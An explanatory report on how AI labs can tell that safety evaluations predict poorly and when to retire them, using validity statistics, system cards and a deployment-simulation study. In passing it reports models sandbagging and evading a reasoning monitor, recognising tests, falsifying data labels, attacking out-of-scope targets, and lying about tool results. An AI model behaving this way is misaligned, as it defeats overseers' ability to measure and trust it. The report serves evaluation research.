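# How and when AI labs should retire safety evaluations that predict poorly

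## What is a safety evaluation meant to predict, and what does retiring one mean?

A safety evaluation is a test of an AI model, used to judge the risk of developing, using or releasing it. Labs, the companies that build the most capable models, run many of these tests around each release and publish the results in a document called a system card. OpenAI, Anthropic and several other labs each have a frontier safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required protections, so evaluation results can affect which protections a model needs. These policies have also served as a foundation for rules including California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI.

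A safety evaluation should predict something beyond its own results. Some predict very little, and a lab that discovers this has to decide whether to keep relying on the evaluation, fix it or drop it. That decision is hard partly because people can mean different things when they call an evaluation "bad".

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) defines the two main kinds of evaluation. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as design a biological weapon or copy itself onto a new server. An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave, for example whether it pursues goals that its users never intended. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) had already used this distinction and predicted that comprehensive alignment evaluations would be the hardest to build.

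OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model released in September 2026, includes harmless examples of both kinds. The Internal Research Debugging Evaluation measures a capability by having the model find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours to days to solve. Fixing a bug hurts nobody, but the test counts as a dangerous-capability evaluation because OpenAI's framework treats AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research, as a category of danger alongside biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

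The alignment example is the Broken Search Tool test. OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally require a search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts how often the model's final message omits that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra.

A measure of a model's capability cannot replace a measure of its propensity to cause harm, or vice versa. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if they had dangerous tools, found that a model's general capability is largely unrelated to its propensity to misuse those tools under pressure.

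### From a score to a decision

Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test, or 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI reported that this fell below its indicative threshold for "High" capability, and it concluded from its suite of five tests that Astra does not reach High in AI self-improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch's commentary on the company's policy, describes a High model as one that helps about as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer. Reaching that level triggers security controls. The score is therefore evidence for a claim about the model, that it is less useful than such an engineer, and that claim supports a decision not to add security controls on this ground.

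The score is a plain count. Everything after it is prediction.

Using Astra's 32 fixes on the 41 bugs to judge how good it is at debugging means predicting its performance on bugs outside the test. If the 41 were a random sample, chance alone would leave a 95% interval of roughly 63% to 88% for its success rate. A model may also be capable of more than it did on the test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and distinguishes that competence from performance, the success an observer sees. OpenAI accepts this point and treats its capability results as lower bounds, since better prompting, further training or longer runs could improve them.

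The next prediction is from debugging ability to research ability as a whole. OpenAI chose debugging because bugs waste computing time and because fixing them takes a lot of searching but no new infrastructure, so it expects progress in debugging to be an early sign of wider research ability. That is a reasonable guess, but it could be wrong, because a model might be excellent at fixing bugs and still be unable to choose which experiment to run.

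The decision that follows implies a forecast that a model below the threshold will not cause severe harm that the protections triggered by a High rating would have prevented. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A lab could measure debugging perfectly and still have put the threshold in the wrong place. In Astra's case, rather little depended on this rating, because the model had reached Critical, the framework's top level, in cybersecurity, and OpenAI had already tightened security for that reason.

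A test's criterion is the real outcome its scores are supposed to predict, and its predictive validity is how well they predict it. The criterion changes along the chain: for the first prediction it is success on other bugs, for the second it is a measurable speed-up in OpenAI's research, and for the decision it is harm. A test may predict success on other bugs well but harm badly, so evaluators can judge how well it predicts only after they name the outcome.

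Anthropic's reports have the same structure. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic said that the model does not cross its threshold for automated AI research and "is not close to substituting for" the company's own scientists and engineers. It also rated the model's overall alignment risk as very low, a forecast that later events weakened. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

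### Five complaints about evaluations

In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications that criticise benchmarks, the standard tasks and scoring rules researchers use to compare models. They sorted the criticisms into nine groups but found many hard to place. For instance, a test set written only in English could count as a cultural problem, a problem of narrow scope, or a failure to measure what the test is named for. When deciding whether to retire an evaluation, labs need to distinguish five complaints, because they require different evidence and different remedies.

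| Complaint | What is wrong | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Models score so near the top that the test no longer separates them | In the scores themselves |
| Contamination | The model's training data contained test questions or answers | In training data, or in results on fresh questions |
| Faulty questions or grading | Some items have wrong answers or no solution, or the grader makes mistakes | In an item-by-item review |
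| A question that no longer matters | The decision no longer depends on the answer | In the framework, or in the decision itself |
| Failure to predict | Scores do not forecast the criterion | In a comparison with outcomes outside the test |

A test can have any one of these without the others, and the Astra card contains cases that come close to showing this. OpenAI dropped two cybersecurity tests that it had used to detect High capability, an internal set of hacking puzzles and a public benchmark named CVE-Bench, because models had saturated them. Nothing suggests that the high scores had misled anyone, since Astra was at least as capable as they indicated. But OpenAI could no longer use the tests to distinguish Astra from its predecessors.

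Contamination can likewise inflate a score without making the conclusion drawn from it wrong. ExploitBench requires a model to turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspects that exposure to old vulnerabilities inflated the result. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to break in. OpenAI therefore built a second version from vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training cutoff. Astra still far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and found two previously unknown flaws while doing so.

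Faults in questions and grading are often the easiest to fix. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of how well models find vulnerabilities, could not accurately trace a demonstrated attack to its root cause. OpenAI added a second check and reported the problem to the maintainer. If such a fault affects every model about equally, the ranking may still be correct even though the individual scores are wrong.

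OpenAI removed persuasion risks from its framework in 2025 and assigned them to other rules, such as restrictions on political campaigning. A persuasion test would therefore no longer inform decisions under the framework, even if it predicted real influence on voters very well.

Failure to predict is the hardest of the five to see, since a test with this problem can seem sound in every other respect. One of OpenAI's biology evaluations had the model design DNA sequences that bind strongly to certain proteins. Astra beat a freely available design program 11.27% of the time, against a threshold of 90%, so the test was far from saturated. But the "right answers" came from another computer model, BPNet, and OpenAI concedes that a gain measured this way might not mean better binding in a real laboratory. OpenAI also expects that, over time, a model could score well by copying BPNet's mistakes.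 Nobody had established that the test predicts at all. OpenAI did not show that it predicts badly, but that difference may matter little to a lab that has to act on the result.

### Keep, repair, demote or withdraw

A lab that doubts a test can keep, repair, demote or withdraw it. Keeping a test means leaving it in its present role. Repairing it means correcting questions, replacing the grader or writing new items. Demoting it means still running it but relying on it only for a weaker purpose, and withdrawing it means no longer running or reporting it. In this report, retiring an evaluation means ending its role in a stated decision, by demoting or withdrawing it. Labs use such terms more loosely, and OpenAI mostly uses "retired" and "deprecated" to mean withdrawn.

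All four appear in the Astra card. OpenAI kept a test in which models predict how well variants of a virus shell will package, but replaced two other tests used for the same threshold. It repaired MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, by keeping the most informative problems and replacing the saturated ones. It more or less demoted HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. OpenAI believes HealthBench is nearing the point where noise hides any further gain, and recommends a newer professional version for tracking progress, but still reports the old one for completeness. It withdrew the saturated hacking puzzles.

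A repaired evaluation is partly a new test, so its scores are no longer comparable with those of earlier models, and any evidence that the old version was predictive may not apply to the new one.

The definition of retirement mentions a stated decision because a single test usually informs several. Two uses matter most. In reassuring use, a lab takes a low score as evidence that a model is not dangerous in the way tested, which labs call ruling the danger out. In alarm use, a lab takes a high score as a reason to investigate or add protections. In alignment evaluations, a low score means little misbehaviour and a high score means much. A test can fail in one use and still work in the other, because low and high scores mislead for different reasons. A low score is untrustworthy if the model hides an ability or its testers fail to draw it out. Contamination, a leaked answer or lax grading can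 give a high score to a model that lacks the ability.

A model can hide its capabilities during an evaluation. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers it had deliberately got wrong. This isn't evidence that Astra underperforms without being told to, but it weakens any argument that rests on a low score alone.

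Tests that cannot rank the strongest models may still give sufficient reason to apply safeguards to all of them. In the same card, Astra passed the indicative thresholds on three of the four biology tests for High capability. OpenAI thinks two of those three may be saturated and is considering retiring them, but it still treated the model as High, as a precaution, and kept the matching safeguards.

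Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, encountered the same asymmetry when testing alignment. In a simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, which is clearly cause for alarm. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, but it also showed evaluation awareness, meaning it recognised that it was being tested, in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this awareness and a testing window of three days, Apollo judged that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. The test therefore failed to provide reassurance about Astra, although a high rate would still have deserved a closer look.

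Alarming results can also mislead. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges with internet access apparently left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment. The institute noted that if Astra does this only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real settings, and it began follow-up experiments. This kind of doubt is less of a problem for an alarming result than for a reassuring one, because the first response to an alarming result is to investigate further.

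### Retirement in the life of a benchmark

Guidance on test quality has given labs little help in deciding whether to retire an evaluation. For *BetterBench* (2024), Reuel, Hardy and colleagues interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers and divided a benchmark's life into five stages: design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. They scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, which cover every stage except retirement. The team's policy brief, Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), lists 14 criteria for design, 11 for implementation, 19 for documentation, 3 for maintenance and none for retirement, a total of 47 rather than 46.

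The omission was sensible because most of the benchmarks were still in use, and nobody can score how well a developer handles a retirement that has not happened. Reuel and colleagues do describe good practice: developers should tell users about the plan, point them to alternatives, archive the data and code, and mark the benchmark as retired wherever its results appear. This advice is for a benchmark's developers, who can retire it for everyone, whereas a lab that merely uses the benchmark can only stop relying on it for a particular decision.

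They also give three reasons to retire a benchmark: it is saturated, its task is no longer relevant, or something better has arrived. Failure to predict is not on the list. Their scores wouldn't reveal that failure either, because the scoring doesn't cover whether a benchmark truly measures its subject, which they left to experts in each field. A benchmark could get full marks for clear documentation, working code and a responsive contact person even if its results predicted nothing.

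## How can anyone tell that an evaluation predicts poorly?

Researchers in psychometrics, the science of testing people, have studied this question for more than a century, mostly in education and hiring. Their basic method is to collect test scores, wait for the outcome the test is meant to predict, and compare the two. AI safety evaluators can use the same method, but they often lack data on outcomes. They therefore need to know how much a comparison can show when data are scarce, and what they could measure in place of the outcome they care about most.

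### Validity belongs to a use of the scores

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a test's scores, not of the test itself. The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies publish jointly, accordingly treat the phrase "the validity of the test" as a mistake. For example, evidence that a mathematics test puts students in the right course does not show that the test can be used to judge their teachers.

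Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this view into a procedure for writing out every inference between the test answers and the decision, then checking each one. The reasoning from Astra's 32 fixed bugs to OpenAI's decision about security controls is an argument of this kind, and some of its inferences are better supported than others. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), machine learning has well-established conditions for inferring performance on new data from a benchmark score, but treating the score as a measure of some broader ability requires further assumptions.

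A lab should treat evidence against an evaluation as evidence against a particular use of it. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, described validity as a matter of degree and noted that new findings can strengthen or undermine it.

How well a test predicts also depends on who takes it. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes two earlier studies in which language models took personality tests written for humans. The models' answers clustered in arbitrary ways that did not match the traits found in people, so a score that is meaningful for a job applicant may not be for a chatbot. Similarly, a test that predicted well for one generation of models, which answered at once, might predict poorly for a later generation that reasons for an hour or recognizes that it is being tested.

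Messick names two main threats to the interpretation of a test score. One is that the test is too narrow. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that matched 194,955 public benchmark questions to the capabilities relevant to the EU AI Act. None covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, although labs' own evaluations test for some of these. The other threat is that scores reflect something irrelevant, such as how well a model handles a clumsy tool interface.

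Fixing such faults is worthwhile, but *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) points out that cleaner questions and labels do not by themselves show that a revised benchmark's scores are related to outcomes outside the test.

### How to measure prediction

The usual measure is the validity coefficient (*r*), the correlation between test scores and the criterion. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. If *r* is 0.30, a model that scores one standard deviation above average on the test will, on average, be 0.30 standard deviations above average on the criterion. The scores account for 9% of the variation in the criterion (0.30 squared).

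Hiring methods do little better than that. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best single predictor of job performance is the structured interview, with an average validity of 0.42. Unstructured interviews average 0.19.

Researchers can run a predictive study, which gives the test first and records the outcome later, or a concurrent study, which gathers both at about the same time, for instance by running a new deception test on models whose behaviour in use the lab already knows. The concurrent design is quicker and can work. Fine (2025) found no significant difference in the validity of the same assessment between existing customers and applicants at two large financial institutions. But a concurrent result deserves less trust when the test's designers knew the outcomes, because an AI evaluator who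 has read about last year's incidents can easily build a test that "predicts" them.

A test can have a respectable validity coefficient and still be redundant. Incremental validity is how much the test improves a forecast already made from other information. With two predictors, the share of variation that they explain together is

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with the criterion and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Suppose a model's general capability correlates 0.6 with the criterion, and a specialised safety test correlates 0.5. General capability alone explains 36% of the variation. If the two predictors correlate 0.8 with each other, adding the safety test raises this to 36.1%, and the lab has learned almost nothing from it. If they correlate only 0.2, the figure rises to 51%. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* applies this standard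 to tests of common sense, checking whether they add information beyond indicators of general capability.

Many safety decisions are yes-or-no, and a correlation doesn't show how often a test misses dangerous models or flags harmless ones. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless models that it clears. The likelihood ratio combines the two. It is sensitivity / (1 − specificity) for a high score and (1 − sensitivity) / specificity for a low score. Multiplying the odds of danger before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards, so a result with a ratio of 1 is uninformative.

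Imagine two tests that a lab runs on the same 40 models, 10 of which are truly dangerous:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Harmless models flagged | 10 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Specificity | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Likelihood ratio of a high score | 2.7 | 12 |
| Likelihood ratio of a low score | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Correlation with danger | 0.49 | 0.48 |

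The two tests have almost the same correlations but suit different uses. Test B works well as an alarm, because four of the five models it flags are dangerous, but it offers little reassurance, because 6 of the 35 models it clears are dangerous too. Test A is better for reassurance, since only one of the 21 models it clears is dangerous, though that rate may still be too high if the danger is a pandemic. If dangerous models were rarer, these proportions would change but the likelihood ratios would not. A lab that knew only the correlations could easily stop using a test for the purpose it serves well.

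An evaluation has to meet a higher standard when it is used to reassure. Barnett and Thiergart point out in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that a model's failure on a test rules out a danger only if the model would need to be able to pass the test to do the dangerous thing. This means the test's sensitivity has to be close to 1. They think evaluators might be able to justify this assumption for human misuse, where experts know the likely routes to harm. They see no clear way to justify it for an AI acting on its own, which might find a route that no human would take.

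A precursor evaluation tests a simpler ability that is expected to appear before the dangerous one. For these evaluations, Barnett and Thiergart add the condition that the gap between the two must be long enough for evaluators to notice the simpler ability before the dangerous one appears. They argue that nobody can yet predict how long that gap will be, or even whether there will be one.

### What a weak correlation can hide

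Suppose researchers have 22 models, as Apollo Research did in a study covered later, and find a correlation of 0.30 between a test and its criterion. To find the margin of error, they convert *r* with Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] = 0.31

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), which is 0.23 for 22 models. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval from about −0.14 to 0.64. The test might have no predictive value, or it might predict better than any hiring method on Sackett and colleagues' list. The researchers would need about 44 models to distinguish a correlation of 0.30 from zero.

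The observed correlation may also be too low, for example because the criterion is noisy. If reviewers often disagree about how harmful the same incident was, even a perfect test could not match their ratings. Dividing *r* by the square root of the criterion's reliability (the share of its variation that isn't random error) estimates what the correlation would be without that noise. Sackett and colleagues use a reliability of 0.6 for ratings of job performance, which would raise a correlation of 0.30 to 0.30/√0.6, or 0.39. They do not correct for noise in the test, because whoever makes the decision has to use the noisy scores.

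Another reason is range restriction. Colleges see grades only for the students they enrol, and labs see behaviour in deployment only for the models they release. If a lab holds back models that score badly, the released ones will have a narrower range of scores, which weakens the correlation. Call the standard deviation of all the scores divided by that of the observed ones U. The corrected correlation is

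r′ = Ur / √[1 + r²(U² − 1)]

With U at 1.5, 0.30 becomes 0.43. Making both corrections, reliability first, gives 0.53.

So a lab could report either 0.30 or 0.53 from the same 22 models. The two corrections add no data, and they increase the uncertainty along with the estimate. After the correction for reliability alone, the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.83.

In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers in personnel psychology had overcorrected for range restriction for decades, and they lowered many average validity estimates by 0.10 to 0.20. They objected to where the values of U in the correction formula came from, not to the formula itself.

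To calculate U, researchers need the spread of scores among all applicants, and normally only predictive studies have it. In some of those studies, the employer hired people on the test itself. Hiring the top half that way cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 0.60, which makes U 1.67. But roughly 80% of studies test current employees, whom the employer chose by some other method. If that method correlates 0.5 with the test, and the employer took the top 30%, the standard deviation falls only to 0.90. Researchers had been applying large corrections from predictive studies to all studies. Sackett and colleagues found that one European review of cognitive ability tests had values of U for 20 of its 120 studies. The review's corrections for noise and range together raised the average validity from 0.29 to 0.62, although 78% of the studies tested current employees.

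The revision changed which tests looked worth using. Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimated validity of cognitive ability tests from 0.51 to 0.31, and they cite a newer review of studies from this century where the estimate is 0.23. The tests' incremental validity fell by an even larger proportion. Removing them from a set of six predictors reduced the set's combined validity by 0.20 under the old estimates, but by only 0.05 under the new ones.

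Some psychologists reject the revision. Oh, Le and Roth described conditions in which range restriction matters even among current employees. Sackett and colleagues accept that such conditions exist but think they are rare, because the original hiring method would have to be very selective and very similar to the test. Other critics reply that the largest dataset on cognitive ability does report the spread of scores in each sample, and that those spreads were narrow. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, a response to Oh and colleagues, Sackett's team says it supports correction whenever researchers have the information to do it properly.

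When the information needed for a correction is missing, Sackett and colleagues prefer not to correct, because a small underestimate of validity is better than a large overestimate. That seems right for hiring, but less obviously right for safety evaluations, where underestimating validity could lead a lab to retire a test that works. A lab that wants to keep a favourite test has a motive to overestimate its validity. Publishing the raw figure, the corrected figure and the source of U would let outsiders see whether the lab has favoured a low or a high estimate. Labs have an advantage over employers because they can usually test the models they never released and measure the full spread directly.

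### Rare events, related models and prevented harm

Employers can check a hiring test by watching thousands of people do the job. The disasters that frontier safety frameworks are meant to prevent are rare, and a test's sensitivity to something that has never happened is undefined. A handful of cases would not settle much either. A test that caught all five known dangerous models could still miss up to 45% of dangerous models in general.

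Clean results also give only an upper limit on how often an event happens. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so n trials without an event rule out only rates above roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, the rate could still be 1%. After 10,000, it could still be 0.03%, which would mean 300,000 events over a billion uses. Even these limits hold only if the test runs resemble real use. By the same arithmetic, if a lab released 20 models without a catastrophe, the risk per release could still be about 14%.

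A lab's successive models also tend to share data, design and training methods, so ten of them may count as far fewer than ten independent observations. Linguists have the same problem with languages such as Spanish and Italian, which share features partly because both come from Latin. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes how researchers in that field account for the family tree in their statistics. It warns that a single adjustment for each family captures only part of the dependence, because it ignores how languages within the family are related.

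Researchers would have trouble drawing a family tree of AI models because labs disclose little about how they train them. They can partly infer how closely models are related from the text the models generate. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates how differently models generate text and finds that this helps to predict how often they give the same wrong answers. In a comparison of 30 models, an existing method that infers lineage from outputs added nothing to that prediction, so knowing which models descend from which may not be enough to predict shared errors.

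If the 22 models above were really seven families of near-copies, the interval around the correlation of 0.30 would run from about −0.59 to 0.86. Relatedness can also create a misleading correlation. If one careful lab's models score well on a deception test and behave well in use, scores and behavior will correlate across labs even if the test cannot distinguish that lab's better models from its worse ones. Checking whether the correlation holds within each family would help, provided the families are large enough.

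The most awkward problem is that when a lab prevents the harm a test predicted, it also removes the evidence that the test was right. Suppose 8 of 20 models would cause serious harm if a lab released them unprotected. A test flags 10 models, including 7 of those 8, so its correlation with danger is 0.61. The lab adds protections to all 10, and the protections work. The only recorded harm then comes from the one dangerous model that the test cleared. The correlation between being flagged and causing harm is now −0.23, which makes a flag look like a sign of safety. An auditor who retired the test on this basis would be removing the test that prompted the lab to prevent serious harm from seven models.

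Safeguards can make an accurate evaluation look like a false alarm by preventing the harm it predicted. Evaluators can partly address this by measuring danger before the safeguards act, either by studying a version of the model without them or by counting the attacks they blocked. Without such a measure, a lab could describe any false alarm as a disaster averted. The lab's claim would be more credible if it wrote down in advance what blocked attempts it expected to see.

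This problem affects low scores less. A lab usually does nothing in response to a low score, so a danger the test missed can still appear after release. Experience after release is therefore a better check on low scores used as reassurance than on high scores used as alarms, unless other tests have already triggered the protections.

### What can stand in for the real outcome

Messick acknowledged that small samples, unreliable criteria or restricted ranges sometimes make it impossible to compare scores with outcomes. Evaluators can then put more weight on other evidence, such as how well they understand what the test measures and how relevant that is to the outcome. AI safety often has all three problems. Barnett and Thiergart add that evaluators have no track record of accurate forecasts and may see few generations of models before dangerous ones arrive. But labs can still learn something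 from each of the partial criteria that are available.

The best of these substitutes is probably behaviour in deployment for alignment evaluations, and a controlled human trial for evaluations of whether a model could help someone cause harm. Later and harder tests rank last for both. Incidents are hard to rank because a single one can refute a reassuring claim, but a lack of them shows very little.

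**Later and harder tests** take few resources, and a lab can run them before release. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes that a developer submit its evaluation results to a regulator, which then builds a more varied set of tests. The developer, who can't run these tests, predicts whether the model will pass each one. If the predictions are little better than guesses, the developer probably doesn't understand how its results carry over to new situations. Chan concedes that running more evaluations might be more useful, and that perhaps nobody can make such predictions well.

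The deeper weakness is that the second test may be no better than the first. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which examines 56 benchmarks, notes that few if any have been through this kind of validation, so researchers may be checking a new benchmark against an invalid one. Tests can also share a flaw. If a model recognises two alignment evaluations as tests and behaves well in both, their results will agree, but neither will predict how it behaves elsewhere. Disagreement is more informative, because it means at least one of the two is misleading for the use in question.

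Controlled human trials randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without the model's help. The difference in their success, often called uplift, measures the danger much more directly than a score on a set of questions, and random assignment separates the model's contribution from the participants' skill. But the task has to be a harmless stand-in for the real one, and volunteers may lack the patience and resources of a determined attacker. Trials are also slow and expensive, and a trial of a single model gives a lab only one data point about whether its cheaper tests predict uplift. A trial of how much a model helps people is also little use for judging what the model would do by itself.

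**Behaviour in deployment** provides a very large amount of evidence from real users. It suits alignment evaluations because everyday faults, such as hiding a failed search, happen often enough for labs to count them. It is much less useful for evaluations of biological weapons risk, because the few people who would misuse a model this way have strong reasons to hide what they are doing. Labs also see only what their monitors catch, and a monitor that misses the same subtle deception as the evaluation will make the evaluation look accurate. The evidence arrives after the release decision that the evaluation was meant to inform, so it can only improve later decisions.

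**Incidents** are the closest of these to the harm itself. If a lab used a test to rule out a danger and the model then causes it, the lab has a strong reason to stop using that test for reassurance, however good its correlations were. But incident counts depend on who attacks, how well the victims defend themselves and who reports it, as well as on the model. Labs also rarely know how often harm could have happened but didn't. A year without incidents might mean that the test was right, but it might equally mean that the safeguards worked or that nobody tried to cause harm.

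## How well have alignment evaluations predicted behaviour in deployment?

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI checked some of the company's own tests against behaviour in deployment. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed a lot between models, a set of difficult prompts did about as well as a coin toss at predicting whether each would become more or less common. Simulating deployment, the alternative they proposed, predicted the direction of change better, but overall it did not beat a forecast that nothing would change.

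### How deployment simulation works

The new method, deployment simulation, replays conversations that people had with an older model. The researchers sample user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic. For each one, they give the unreleased model the conversation up to and including that message and have it write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. For each known kind, a grader (another language model with fixed instructions) labels every reply, and the share it flags becomes the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the share flagged with the forecast.

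The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. The team left out business accounts, the coding agent Codex, chats with attached files and temporary chats, so the results cover only part of ordinary ChatGPT use.

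They tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of misalignment, such as lying about what a tool returned or falsely claiming to have finished a task. In one of these, calculator hacking, the model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search.

For GPT-5.4, the team filed a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release it made the simulation more realistic, filed new forecasts on 20 April, and looked at the real rates the next day. The team therefore made its main forecasts without seeing the results, but not entirely before release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

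Williams and colleagues compared simulation with two other ways of forecasting. One assumed that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The other used Challenging Prompts, a collection of real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company uses this collection for system cards and launch decisions. It covers nine of the categories, all of them disallowed content. Tests for disallowed content count as alignment evaluations, but none of these tests for deception.

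### What Challenging Prompts got right and wrong

Over three launches, the nine categories give 27 changes in real rates, 13 of them by a factor of at least 1.5. Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction of 7 of those 13 changes, and simulation correctly predicted 12.

The gap between the two methods is uncertain because it rests on only 13 cases. With so few, the prompts' underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 77%. The methods disagreed in five cases, and three of those concerned extremism, where the prompts were saturated. Every model had a failure rate of zero on them, so Challenging Prompts predicted no change each time, while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. Without extremism, Challenging Prompts got 7 of 10 cases right and the other method got 9. If small changes count too, the scores are 16 of 27 and 20 of 27. For GPT-5.4, the only launch with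 frozen forecasts, each method got 7 of 9.

The prompts were worse at predicting how much a rate would change. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate on prompts about sexual content involving minors fell from 8.7% to 0.9%, but the rate in real use fell only from 9.4 to 7.2 per 100,000 replies. With GPT-5.4, the failure rate on prompts about non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% to zero, but the rate in real use fell only from about 13 to 11 per 100,000, so a lab would have been wrong to take the zero as reassurance.

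The scores also seem to have reflected a general shift in each model more than changes in particular behaviours. Excluding extremism, the prompts predicted that all eight rates would rise with GPT-5.1, but four rose and four fell. They predicted that all eight would fall with GPT-5.2, but three rose and five fell. Simulation had some of the same trouble, predicting a fall in every category for GPT-5.2.

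The way OpenAI chose the prompts probably explains part of this. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 messages resemble the difficult prompts. One model fails on 10% of those and on 2 of the remaining messages, or 3 failures per 100,000. Its successor fails on only 5% of the difficult messages but on 4 of the others, or 4.5 per 100,000. The failure rate on the test halves, but users see 50% more failures. A test of only difficult prompts can't detect that increase, because it contains no ordinary messages and doesn't show how common difficult ones are.

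### What counts against simulation

Simulation can forecast a rate directly. To get rates from Challenging Prompts, the team fitted a line for each category to the results of three earlier models, which is very little data. The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate | Simulation | No change | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | not covered |
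| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | not covered |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | not covered |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 53.9 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

For its formal tests, the team scored each forecast by how improbable it made the outcome. If a method forecasts a rate p, and the graders flag K of N replies, its penalty is

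−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. Simulation beat Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories, and its average penalty was lower (p = 0.047). The team doesn't treat this as confirmation, because it corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

Simulation predicted better than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher (p = 0.66). That average depends mostly on a few common behaviours, because the penalty gives them the most weight. Simulation gained a great deal by predicting that lying about tools would triple, but it lost about as much on fabricated facts, and more on calculator hacking. Without fabricated facts, its average penalty would have been lower than the no-change forecast's. These data are therefore not enough to tell which forecast is better overall. Simulation requires replaying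 hundreds of thousands of conversations, and it has not yet been shown to predict better than copying the last model's figures.

OpenAI emphasises that simulation did better than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times. Choosing those categories favours simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong in them. Nobody knows before release which categories they will be. The forecast of no change did better in six of the other nine categories.

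Simulation's largest error was on calculator hacking, which it underestimated 21-fold, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by only about threefold. After repeating the exercise with GPT-5.4's own conversations, the team traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated system and the real one. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the real system. They have since fixed the difference they suspect most, which is encouraging, but only later forecasts can show whether it was the cause.

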